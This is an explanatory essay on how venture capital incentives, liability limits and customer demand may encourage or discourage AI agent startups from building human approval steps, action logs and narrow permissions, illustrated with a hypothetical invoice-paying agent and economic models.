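# How venture funding criteria shape safety features in AI agent startups

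## How venture capital works and what safety features an agent can have

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as sending email or changing records. Many companies that sell agents are young, build on larger firms' AI models, and rely on venture capital, which is money that investors put into startups in exchange for shares. Each company must decide how much its agent may do before a person checks its work. It can build in human oversight, which lets a person approve, watch, correct or stop the agent's actions. It can add logging, which keeps a lasting record of what the agent did, and with which tools and data, for later inspection. It can also limit the agent by design, through narrow permissions, spending caps or an isolated environment. The term "safety features" covers these three things but not others, such as a model's training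 to refuse harmful requests. People disagree about whether investors' criteria push startups toward safety features or away from them, and nobody appears to have measured the link directly.

### Funds, rounds and skewed returns

A venture fund is usually a limited partnership. Its limited partners, often pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, supply the money. The general partner, which is the venture firm, picks the companies and manages the investments. Limited partners stay passive, as Carta's *The anatomy of a modern fund structure* explains, and can lose no more than they committed. The general partner typically earns a yearly fee plus a share of the profits. It commonly has about ten years to turn the fund's shares in startups into cash. That happens at an exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange.

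Startups raise this money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product, a Series A for turning early customers into a working business, and Series B, C and later rounds for growth. In each round the company issues new shares at a negotiated price, so an investor who pays $5 million for a fifth of a company values it at $25 million. *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026), which draws on more than 1,000 recent rounds, reports a median valuation for AI startups of $25 million at seed and $90 million at Series A.

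A startup has to show enough progress to raise another round before its money runs out, and one that last raised at a high valuation has to show more. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey of US venture capital, warns that startups without fast growth risk a "down round", a new round at a lower valuation. It also finds that the time between rounds has shrunk, especially for AI companies. *Venture Beacon Q1 2026* (2026), from the law firm Fenwick, appears to conflict with this, since it finds that the median wait from seed to Series A was still long by historical standards. That median is not specific to AI, though, so AI startups could still be raising faster than the typical startup.

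Venture investors fund companies in stages so they can learn more before committing all the money. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) illustrates this with a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $100 minus $110, a loss of $10, so nobody should fund it without more information. If a test comes out positive one time in ten, and a positive result raises the chance of success to 10 percent, the project is worth $1,000 minus $110, or $890, after a positive result. Since that happens a tenth of the time, the test is worth paying for at any price below $89. An early round works like that test. The investor gets information as well as shares, then puts more money into the few companies that do well and stops funding the others.

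Kerr and his co-authors studied US startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested, and those supplied about half of the gross return. Many sale prices were missing, so the economists had to assume values for them, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. In a portfolio of twenty companies, those proportions would mean eleven losses and roughly one company producing half of the fund's gross return. A startup that doubles its investors' money is a success by ordinary standards, but it has little effect on the fund's result.

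Investors also have trouble predicting which companies will succeed most. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave startups at the first investment with the eventual returns, and found a correlation of 0.1. The data cover only startups the firm funded, so they don't show how well it screened out the others.

Venture returns have become even more skewed toward a few companies. SpaceX listed in the first half of 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, and PitchBook-NVCA expected the SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic listings together to generate more value than all US venture-backed exits since 2000. Many venture investors and their limited partners hold no shares in any of the three.

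### How an agent product fits together

The application layer consists of companies that build products on AI models, usually other companies' models. *Vertical AI Agents*, a guide from the early-stage venture firm CRV, names several: Decagon and Sierra answer customer-support inquiries, Avoca takes calls and books visits for plumbers and roofers, and CodeRabbit reviews software code. Even among the best-known agents, nearly all run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Depending on so few suppliers is a business risk. In April 2025, Anthropic cut off a coding startup's access to its models while OpenAI was preparing to buy that startup, according to CRV's *AI Agent Startups*.

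A hypothetical startup sells an agent that pays a company's invoices. The model reads each incoming invoice and proposes what to do next. The agent acts through separate tools that search the inbox, look up purchase orders and send payment instructions to the bank. Permissions determine which tools it may use and under what conditions. Integration is the work of connecting the agent to the customer's systems and data. Here, it links the tools to the customer's email, accounting software and bank account, so the agent can make a payment instead of only describing one.

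The startup's own application code sits between the model and the bank. CRV advises founders to let the model choose an action but have this code carry it out, so that the code can catch a bad decision before it reaches a live system. Most of the safety features below are part of this code, so the startup can build them without access to the model's inner workings.

### Four controls on the invoice agent, and what they cost

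The invoice agent can have four controls. Two are forms of human oversight: a person in the finance department must approve any payment above $5,000, and a stop button halts all further payments. The third is logging, with an action log that records each invoice, each tool the agent used, the data it relied on and the name of anyone who approved a payment. The fourth is constrained design, in the form of a narrow payment permission that lets the agent pay only suppliers already on the customer's list, using the bank details on file, from one account with a daily cap.

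A fraudster now sends an invoice for $4,800 in a real supplier's name, with a new bank account number. The approval step misses it because the sum is under the limit, but the narrow permission blocks the payment because the account does not match. If the startup had left that permission out, the agent would have sent the money, and an accountant could have used the log to trace how it happened. The stop button would have prevented the next such payment but could not have reversed this one.

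These controls impose different kinds of burdens on different people. No published figures exist for a product quite like this, so the numbers below are illustrative.

The approval step takes some engineering because the agent has to pause, notify someone, keep its place and resume, perhaps two days later. The larger burden is the customer's time. If 1,000 invoices arrive each month, 80 of them exceed $5,000 and each review takes four minutes, the finance department spends a little over five hours a month on approvals. If every invoice needed approval, the figure would be about 67 hours, and the customer might see little reason to use an agent. Approvals also cause delays, since a large invoice that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday.

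Logging hardly slows a payment, but the startup has to pay for engineering and storage, and protect a growing file of sensitive financial data. Reading the log takes staff time, but a log that nobody has read still helps after an accident.

To set up the narrow permission, the startup's engineers have to work within the controls that the bank and the accounting software offer, which can lengthen the integration for each new customer. Routine payments then run at full speed, but a person has to add each new supplier to the list before the agent can pay it. A fixed rule like this is quick and cheap to run, though CRV notes that rule-based checks can miss subtle violations, such as a supplier billing twice for the same work under different invoice numbers. A second model could look for those cases, with some added delay and expense.

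A stop button is easy to add to the screen, but engineers also have to make sure that stopping the agent halfway through a batch leaves no invoice paid twice or wrongly marked as paid. The button causes no delay until someone presses it, but someone has to watch the agent closely enough to know when to do so.

Some startups employ the human reviewers themselves instead of leaving review to the customer. Human review and monitoring then become part of the cost of serving each customer. CRV gives this as one reason AI companies can have lower gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product) than traditional software firms.

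Business customers often ask a startup for a SOC 2 report before they sign. In this report, an auditor assesses the company's security controls, such as limits on who can access customer data and procedures for handling a breach. The report is separate from the features above, so the invoice startup could earn a clean one and still sell an agent with no approval step. The auditor examines how the company protects its systems, not whether the agent pays the right people.

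### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person. The scale in widest use here comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define each level by the role left to the user. The idea is old. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts before adopting the five newer levels for its own risk ratings. Applied to the invoice agent, they look like this:

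| Level | User's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | A clerk handles the invoices and calls on the agent to read a document or fill in a form |
| L2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent plan the batch and divide it between them; the clerk can take over any of the agent's work |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent runs the batch and asks for the clerk's views, such as whom to pay first when cash is short; the clerk can pause it and request changes |
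| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential payment |
| L5 | Observer | The agent handles everything; the clerk can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The invoice agent is at L4 because it has a $5,000 approval step. Without that step it would be at L5, even with the same model, tools and bank connection. This illustrates Feng and colleagues' main claim, that developers choose an agent's autonomy and a more capable model does not force them to raise it. Investors describe roughly the same range with the terms "copilot", for a product that helps a professional work, and "autopilot", for one that sells the finished work.

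An agent with a high level of autonomy can still have safety features. Even at L5, the user has a log and an off-switch, and the narrow permission can stay unchanged. Feng and his co-authors distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can reach. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Constrained design mostly limits agency, while an approval step limits autonomy. If a startup removed the approver and tightened the permission at the same time, it would be hard to say offhand whether the product had become more or less safe.

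A lower level of autonomy does not guarantee effective oversight either. The same paper raises concerns about "rubber stamping" at L4, where a bored user approves whatever appears. CRV, which has a commercial interest in agents that need few approvals, similarly argues that an approval step is not real oversight if the reviewer does not know what to inspect. A clerk who clicks "approve" eighty times a month without opening an invoice uses the customer's time without catching any errors.

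### Selection, influence and common causes

If a survey of a hundred invoice-agent startups found that the well-funded ones had fewer approval steps, several things could explain the pattern.

Selection means that investors choose companies that already have, or already lack, a feature. For example, a fund might compare two products and back the one without an approval step because it is faster. Influence means that a company changes its design because of investors. A new board member might urge the company to drop the approval step, or the founders might drop it before the pitch because they expect investors to dislike it. Investors can also favor companies whose products have more control, or ask a company to add it.

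Funding and safety features might also be linked without any influence from investors, because both can depend on the type of customer. A startup that sells to small shops may skip approvals because its customers have no finance department, and may raise money quickly because small shops sign up quickly. A startup that sells to banks may keep detailed logs because bank auditors demand them, and may raise large rounds because bank contracts are large. Company size and sector can also affect both funding and safety features.

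To detect selection, a researcher would need to know what each product looked like when it was pitched, for both the startups that investors funded and those they turned down. Venture firms have these records but seldom publish them. A researcher could partly make up for the missing records by showing investors pairs of invented startups, identical except for the approval step, and asking which founder they would meet. The answers would show which version investors prefer, but not how much that preference affects their decisions when a fund's real money is at stake.

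Testing for influence requires following the same product over time, through archived documentation and release notes. If approval steps tend to disappear in the months after a Series A, while similar startups that did not raise keep theirs, influence becomes the more likely explanation. This test misses influence on founders who redesign before they pitch, because their choice looks like selection in data that begin on pitch day. Only earlier versions of the product or the founders' own testimony could show otherwise.

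To test whether a common cause explains the link between funding and safety features, a researcher can compare startups of similar size, in the same sector, with the same kind of customer. If the link disappears, investors probably did not cause it. The researcher has to match startups by their size before the funding round, because funding makes companies bigger and matching by their size afterward may hide a real effect of the investment.

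All these comparisons also need to include startups that failed, which most lists of agent products leave out. More than half of the venture-backed companies that Kerr and colleagues studied ended at a loss. Staufer and colleagues cover only 30 prominent agents, and one way for an agent to qualify is to have a developer worth at least $1 billion. Their list would not include an invoice startup that kept every approval step and never raised a Series A.

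## The view that venture funding selects against safety features

Critics of venture capital, including two human rights organizations and several American law professors, argue that a fund gains from anything that makes a startup grow faster and loses little when the startup harms someone else. If so, funds will tend to back companies with fewer safeguards, or push the companies they have already backed to take more risk. An invoice startup that keeps every approval step and never raises a Series A may fit this pattern, or it may just have had a poor product. The critics wrote about investors in generative AI or about startups in general, so extending their arguments to agents is an inference.

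### What the critics found

*Silicon Shadows* (2023), by Amnesty International with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is the closest thing to a survey of what AI investors check. It scored the ten largest venture funds with at least one generative AI investment, along with two accelerators (programs that fund and coach very young startups). The eight scoring questions included whether a firm had published a responsible-investment policy and whether it considered a technology's social effects before investing. Nine of the twelve firms scored 0 out of 16, including the accelerator Y Combinator, which had 37 generative AI investments. Techstars, the other accelerator, scored 12 and was the only firm to say that it checked startups for human rights problems before investing.

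None of the twelve firms answered the researchers' letters, so the scores reflect only public documents. A fund that questions founders closely about safety but publishes nothing would score zero. General Catalyst earned a point for due diligence, the checks an investor makes before investing, although it had not disclosed whether it looked into responsible technology. None of the eight questions concerned approval steps, logs or permissions.

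The nine firms could ignore safety altogether without selecting against it. A fund that ignores approval steps will pick startups with and without them, unless those steps slow growth or cost money. Amnesty International's scores don't show whether the firms select against safety, but the legal scholars offer reasons to think that investors prefer riskier companies.

Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, start from the fact that one or two companies produce most of a fund's gains. A fund can spread its bets, but a founder usually has a large share of their money and working life in one company. In the paper's worked example, a founder has a one-in-four chance of about $103 million, a one-in-four chance of about $17 million, and otherwise gets nothing. The average payoff is $30 million, but with the level of caution the model assumes, the founder would swap the gamble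 for a certain $12.75 million. Such a founder may prefer a safer strategy than the fund wants.

Broughman and Wansley think the two sides resolve this with an unwritten bargain in which the founder pursues the risky strategy and the fund offers job security, a soft landing if the company fails, or a chance to sell some shares early. In the example, an early sale of $2 million in shares leaves the average payout unchanged but raises the gamble's value to the founder to about $15.2 million. Other people bear some of the added risk without compensation. This theory is more about influence than selection, and Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that they cannot observe what investors tell founders in private. They infer it from investors' public advice and from how startups behave.

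Pollman (2019), in *Startup Governance*, writes that a startup's early board of directors usually spends little on compliance and internal controls, which she considers reasonable while the company is still finding out whether anyone wants its product. Later, the directors need each round to value the company more highly than the last, so they have reason to put growth first. She cites a 2018 Stanford study in which companies took an average of six years from founding to get serious about corporate governance. Investors on boards may also be overstretched (one held eighteen board seats) and reluctant to police founders whose goodwill they need for future deals.

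Pollman does not claim that boards routinely fail to monitor startups, since the public mostly learns of failures through leaks and legal action. Her subject is the company's own controls, such as board procedures, which customers have less reason to ask about than a product feature such as an approval step. Pollman's more recent *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) names AI as a field that raises new questions about how to allow rapid growth while limiting the dangers to society.

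### Capped losses and harm to outsiders

A fund that pays $5 million for shares in a startup can normally lose no more than that amount, even if the startup's agent does $200 million of damage, but there is no such limit on what the fund can gain.

Suppose a founder can choose between two designs for an agent. Design A is fast to build and sell, and design B is careful. The figures are invented, and the chances of success already account for the risk that an accident ruins the company.

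| | Fast design A | Careful design B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $1 billion exit | 6% | 5% |
| Chance of $200 million in harm to outsiders | 10% | 1% |
| Expected exit value | $60 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $2 million |
| Value of a 15% stake if outsiders bear the harm | $9.0 million | $7.5 million |
| Value of a 15% stake if the company pays for all expected harm | $6.0 million | $7.2 million |

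A fund that cares only about its return prefers A by $1.5 million. If the company had to pay for all the expected harm, the fund would instead prefer B by $1.2 million.

Design A causes $18 million more expected harm than B. If the exit value fairly measures the product's worth to society, A would have to raise the chance of a $1 billion exit by more than 1.8 percentage points to justify that harm, but it raises it by only one point. The fund would choose A for any gain at all. The fund and the public therefore disagree when the fast design adds between zero and 1.8 points. Above 1.8 points, both prefer the fast design, so the argument is not an objection to every risky design.

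Courts can make a company pay for harm, but only up to what it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000. In Shavell's model, care costs *x*, the chance of an accident at that level of care is *p(x)*, and the harm is *ℓ*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)ℓ*. A risk-neutral company with assets *y*, smaller than *ℓ*, minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. It spends less on care because it leaves out the harm it could not pay for.

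Suppose a control for the invoice agent costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million accident from 10 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $18 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost to society. But a company with $10 million in assets can't pay out more than that after an accident, so the control saves it only $0.9 million in expected payments, and it leaves the control out. The company would need about $22 million in assets for the control to pay for itself.

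That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so it has a stronger reason to take care. If a court regarded this control as proper care, the company would find it worth installing with as little as $20 million in assets. The difference is small here because the control prevents most accidents, but Shavell shows that the problem is generally milder under negligence.

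Insurance does not easily solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage for the $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Some companies will therefore rationally decide not to buy such coverage.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to startups that develop the most advanced AI models and finds it very plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt many of them. Most agent startups have far less money than those developers, but an invoice agent could also do far less damage. A startup with $10 million could cover several mistaken payments of $4,800. Shavell's argument applies to rarer accidents, such as a flaw that lets a thief empty many customers' accounts at once.

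*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest to describing this problem for agents. It argues that firms deploying unverified agents keep the gains while spreading the risk across society. Those firms include the startups' customers, so the startups and their investors may be only part of the problem. The paper also urges investors to value companies by their ability to absorb rare, severe losses and to insure and guarantee what their agents do, which would give investors a reason to favor safety features.

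Investors may also sell their shares before the harm comes to light. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes how startups use venture money to charge less than their costs and drive out rivals. The investors can profit even if the company never earns back its losses, as long as the next buyer of the shares believes it will. The paper's main example is Uber, which raised around $24 billion from private investors and lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it listed.

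Wansley and Weinstein write about prices and antitrust law, but something similar could happen with safety. A fund might sell its shares in the invoice startup in year six, and the missing permission might lead to a large theft in year eight. The fund would escape the loss only if the buyer had overlooked the risk and paid full price for the shares.

### What investors and buyers cannot see

A buyer may well miss a safety feature in a sales demonstration. Suppose two founders demonstrate invoice agents, and each agent pays ten invoices within a minute. One agent keeps a full log and can pay only listed suppliers, while the other does neither, but they look the same on the screen. An approval step would be visible, but only as a delay, because the demonstration wouldn't include a fraud for it to stop.

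*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen when buyers cannot judge quality. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

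Investors won't stop funding agents for this reason, because they invest mainly for growth. Akerlof's argument about sellers is more relevant. When buyers judge a whole group by its average, a seller who improves quality shares the benefit with everyone in the group. A founder who spends four months building a log gets the same valuation as one who spends those months on sales features, or a lower one if the second company grows faster.

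Software quality is easier to check than Akerlof's used-car example suggests. An investor could check an agent quickly by asking for a sample log or sending it a fake invoice. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who know what they are selling, a startup may not know how often its own agent makes mistakes. Akerlof expected private institutions to develop where people could profit from identifying good quality. The SOC 2 report is one example, although it leaves out approval steps. So hidden quality explains why investors might overlook safety features only if they don't ask about those features.

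Outsiders have even less information. Legal Talk Network's *We Need to Rein in Silicon Valley Unicorns, Says Law Prof* (2026) introduces a book by the law professor Renée Jones, who warns that startups worth over $1 billion now avoid oversight by staying private. Most startups used to list on a stock exchange within four to seven years. As Wansley and Weinstein point out, private companies do not have to publish their financial statements. Such statements would probably not mention an approval step anyway.

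### Broad permissions and thin margins

Safety features may also lower the numbers investors do see. Suppose the invoice startup has 26 weeks before it tries to raise a Series A, and its engineers connect one customer at a time. If they ask each customer for an administrator's login, which opens the whole accounting system, each connection takes two weeks, so they can finish thirteen. If setting up a narrower permission adds a week to each connection, they can finish only eight. The founder would then go to investors with five fewer customers and a safer product whose advantage is hard for them to see.

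These numbers are invented, and the closest real evidence is general advice to startups. Broughman and Wansley quote Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and venture investor, and his co-author Chris Yeh, who say that founders in a hurry "might invest less in security" and wait for things to break before building quality checks. Broughman and Wansley think this might be sensible for a social network like LinkedIn but more dangerous for products with serious privacy or security risks. An agent with access to a company's bank account seems to belong in the second group. The advice shows that a prominent investor recommended trading security for speed, but it doesn't show how many agent startups do so.

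Human review also lowers the startup's gross margin. Suppose it charges $1.00 per invoice and pays $0.30 for the AI model, which gives it a gross margin of 70 percent. If it employs people to review 20 percent of invoices at $1.00 each, the average cost rises by $0.20 and the margin falls to 50 percent. To get back to 70 percent, the startup would have to charge about $1.67 per invoice. If it reviewed 70 percent of invoices at the original price, it would have no gross margin left.

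An investor who compares the two margins may prefer the startup that skips the review. A startup could also keep the review but have the customer's finance department do it, which would restore the 70 percent margin. Pressure on margins may therefore change who does the review without eliminating it. A log or a supplier list costs much less per invoice, so a startup concerned about margins has little reason to leave them out.

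Investors also don't always insist on healthy margins. Broughman and Wansley describe venture funds that pay for rapid expansion while the startup loses money on each sale. A fund that subsidizes cheap taxi rides could also subsidize invoice reviewers, especially if the reviewers helped the startup win customers, as low fares helped Uber.

### How much an accident costs the investor

An accident can also destroy the company and the investor's stake. The worked example already includes this loss, because its chances of success take accidents into account. If any accident ruins the company, and accidents are equally likely whether or not a startup would otherwise have succeeded, design A would have a 6.7 percent chance of a $1 billion exit without accidents. The company would then be worth about $67 million on average before an accident. An accident would cost its owners that amount and the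 victims $200 million, so the owners would lose about a third as much as they would if they had to pay for the harm.

This makes the judgment-proof problem less severe than the company's bank balance suggests. Victims can collect only from what the company owns, but its owners also lose the value of its future business. The $2 million control pays for itself once the company is worth about $22 million to its owners, even if it has much less in the bank. Walker's figure for the median valuation of AI startups at Series A was $90 million. If an accident would ruin such a company, its investors should want a control that costs $2 million and does not slow growth.

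Investors have less reason to want controls that slow growth, and design B slows it a good deal. They also have less reason to want controls when the company is young and worth little, whereas a company worth $1 billion has more to lose from the accident than its victims do. Pollman likewise expects boards to invest in controls when a lapse threatens a successful exit, and otherwise to put growth first. The case against venture funding is therefore stronger for seed-stage startups than for large ones, and stronger for accidents that hurt strangers without ruining the company.

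*Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) finds that venture firms face persistent litigation, partly because startups often have too little cash to be worth suing. This weakens the claim that a fund can lose only what it invested. But the lawsuits it describes are mostly over securities fraud, business wrongs such as interference with contracts, and breaches of directors' duties to a company. Someone who loses money because of an AI agent's mistake would not obviously have grounds for such a lawsuit against the fund.

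A fund's reputation could matter more. Design A is 9 percentage points more likely to have an accident and is worth $1.5 million more to the fund. If an accident would cost the fund more than about $17 million in future business, Design B becomes the better investment. A large fund that depends on pension funds and universities for money might lose that much after a notorious accident. But funds also need a good reputation among founders, and Pollman thinks this makes them more lenient, as do Broughman and Wansley. A fund known for insisting on approval steps might lose deals to one that doesn't.

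Careful design might also make success more likely. The fund prefers A only because A has a 6 percent chance of a large exit and B has 5 percent. If the log and the narrow permission won enough customers to raise B's chance above 6 percent, the fund would choose B even if it ignored harm to outsiders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives one reason to expect this. In its model, firms that use an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they pay more for a safer one, and competition among these firms generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety. The same could be true of a business that buys an agent, but only for harm that costs the business money. A customer has reason to pay for a narrow permission that keeps its own account from being emptied, but less reason to pay for one that protects strangers.

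## The view that customers make safety profitable and investors follow

Some responsible-investment groups argue that safety features help a startup grow. A business takes a risk when it connects an agent to its bank account or customer records, so it will want approvals, logs and limits first. A startup that offers them will sign more customers, and investors who want growth will back that startup even if they don't care about safety.

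### How controls could win sales

Oliver Nixon, the research lead at the responsible-investment network Reframe Venture, makes this case in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Nixon writes that AI still lacks the security, accountability and transparency that businesses need before they use it in their real work. He says large companies have therefore tightened their purchasing rules, which turns responsible AI into "a sales requirement". Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) also suggests that corporations have held back from using AI at scale because the people they answer to don't trust it. Nixon's article gives no sales figures for startups with and without safety features.

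The earlier example assumed plenty of willing customers, and in the 26 weeks before the founder's Series A, the engineers could connect 13 of them with a broad administrator's login but only 8 with a narrow permission. Suppose instead that the founder pitches to 40 businesses, of which 12 would accept an agent with a narrow permission but only 5 would hand over an administrator's login. The startup would still get 8 customers with the narrow permission, which is all the engineers have time for, but only 5 with the login. If 10 of the 40 would hand over the login, it would again bring in more customers than the narrow permission, 10 compared with 8. So Nixon's argument works for a startup that is short of willing customers, but not for one that is short of engineering time.

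Customer pressure also works better for some safety features than for others. The customer's IT staff grant the agent its access, so they notice right away if it requests an administrator's login. But they may not discover until the first disputed payment that the agent's log omits the data it relied on.

If safety controls win sales, an investor can pick the safer startup by its revenue, without asking about approval steps. This partly answers the objection that safety features are invisible in a demonstration. But a seed-stage startup may have no revenue yet, so its investors have to guess what customers will want.

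### What 56 investors said

Reframe Venture, Project Liberty Institute and the investor network ImpactVC surveyed 56 venture investors about this between September 2025 and February 2026. They also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners. The figures below come from Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026) and ImpactAlpha.

| Respondents' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Companies with stronger responsible-AI practices will tend to do better financially | 73% |
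| The same, among investors with more than five years' experience | 83% |
| Companies that put responsibility at the core of their offer are an investment opportunity | 84% |
| Tools that make AI trustworthy are a significant opportunity | 91% |
| Their own firm is good at assessing AI risk | 14% |
| Their own firm has enough expertise in responsible AI | 27% |

The 73 percent figure is the most relevant to agent startups, but "responsible AI" covers much more than the three safety features. An investor could agree with the statement while thinking of careful handling of personal data. An investor could also agree because well-run companies tend to be good at both safety and sales, even if safety wins no customers. The statement also doesn't specify how much better these companies would do, so an investor who agrees might still prefer a startup that grows faster.

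The 91 percent figure is mostly about businesses that sell safety and assurance tools to other companies. Nixon calls these the "responsibility stack" and compares them to the growth of cybersecurity as an industry. A fund could invest in a company that monitors agents and also in an agent startup that has no monitoring. The 84 percent figure is more relevant to the argument because it concerns companies that sell responsibility as part of their own product. But investors who see an opportunity there could still see a bigger one elsewhere.

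The respondents were also unlikely to be typical investors. The organizers sent the survey to members of Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025). Reframe's network includes 500 venture investors and is dedicated to responsible investment. ImpactVC has more than 700 members, who focus on investments with social benefits. But Reframe also used its newsletter to invite "all VCs" to take part and ask readers to pass the survey on. In early December it reported 50 answers and a goal of 100, and the survey ended with 56.

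Even a random sample of 56 would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 73 percent. Self-selection could matter much more. If only 40 percent of all venture investors think responsible AI pays, but they are four times as likely as other investors to fill in a survey about it, the result would be 73 percent. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a fourfold difference doesn't seem far-fetched for a survey sent through these two networks.

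The organizers also have an interest in the result. Reframe sells memberships, runs training courses for investors, and helped produce a due-diligence toolkit on responsible AI, which Nixon's article recommends. But the survey was anonymous, so respondents had less reason to give flattering answers.

Self-selection probably makes the low figures more striking. If only 14 percent of investors in these networks think their firm is good at assessing AI risk, the share in the rest of the industry may be lower still. It could also be higher, because people who have studied a subject often judge themselves more harshly. But respondents were more confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general, with 74 percent rating their firm as good at assessing them. An earlier survey in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* found a similar gap, with 19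 percent reporting enough expertise on data and AI and 75 percent on the wider issues.

Investors' practice seems to lag well behind their beliefs. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026), by Henry Philipson, reports that fewer than half of the 56 include responsible AI in their due diligence. Philipson is marketing director at the venture firm Beringea and helps lead one of Reframe's programs. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 of the 56 expect responsible companies to do better but never check whether a company is responsible. Those investors may expect revenue to reveal the better companies, or they may not know what to ask. Both the field notes and Nixon favor the second explanation.

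About half the respondents expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money for a fund. Investors might therefore start checking startups for it because their limited partners ask, even if customers never do. Comparing each investor's answers with the startups they later funded would be a better test of the customer argument, but this isn't possible because the survey was anonymous.

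### A model of who pays for safety

Economic theory offers a different kind of support. Nikita Tsoy's model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* has one AI provider and several competing firms that build its model into their business. One example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each side maximizes its own profit:

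- provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending
- firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − firm's own safety spending

The firms alone pay for accidents, so the provider spends on safety only to earn higher fees. "Safety spending" here means collecting data and training the model to make fewer mistakes, and doesn't include approval steps or logs.

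The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee. Next, the firms decide how much safety data of their own to add, and finally they choose how much to sell. At each stage, everyone knows what happened in the earlier ones.

A firm's cost per unit sold is *a + b/n^β*, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model. The provider's data count for less than the firm's own because they are less relevant to the firm's task. The constant *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost when *n* is 1, the model's starting point. The exponent *β* is positive and determines how fast more data reduce the extra cost.

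Suppose *a* is $0.50 per invoice, *b* is $0.10 and *β* is ½. When *n* is 100, the extra cost is one cent, for a total of $0.51. Quadrupling the data to 400 saves only another half cent.

A firm adds data until the next example costs as much as it saves, which happens when *n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*, where *λ* is the price of one example and *A* measures how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. Competition affects the amount of data through *A*. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. The firm ignores its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

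Consider a market of five firms whose products are moderately good substitutes, at 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *β* still at ½, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms will choose about 76 percent more safety data than would be best for industry profit.

That isn't necessarily too much for everyone else. In the same example, the firms choose slightly less data than would maximize the sum of industry profit and consumers' gains, though with eight firms they would choose slightly more. Neither comparison includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

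Adding competitors also does not always make products safer. If the number of firms rises from two to five in a market of the same size, each firm sells less and gains less from lower costs, so it chooses about 22 percent less data. Competition makes firms spend more than they would if they could agree to limit spending, but they may still spend less than they would with fewer rivals.

The provider may spend too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider has half of the bargaining power, and *n* of the provider's examples are worth √*n* of a firm's own on that firm's tasks. The provider then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately. If the firms still add their own data, they make up the shortfall, so accidents don't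 increase. But the industry pays more for the same safety, because several firms do work that the provider could have done once.

### Applying the model to agent startups

Agent startups could be the firms in Tsoy's model, since they build on another company's AI and compete with each other. Competition would then favor safety. But their customers would be the model's consumers, who care about price and don't pay more for a safer product, so the startups would spend on safety only because accidents cost them money through fines or a damaged reputation.

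Nixon's argument fits better if the startup is the provider and the businesses that buy its agent are the firms. Those businesses suffer from the agent's mistakes and will pay more for a safer one. But Tsoy finds that a provider in this position may spend too little on safety. A startup might build a log once for all its customers but negotiate a separate price with each, and so receive only part of what the log is worth. It would still spend something, and more as it gained customers.

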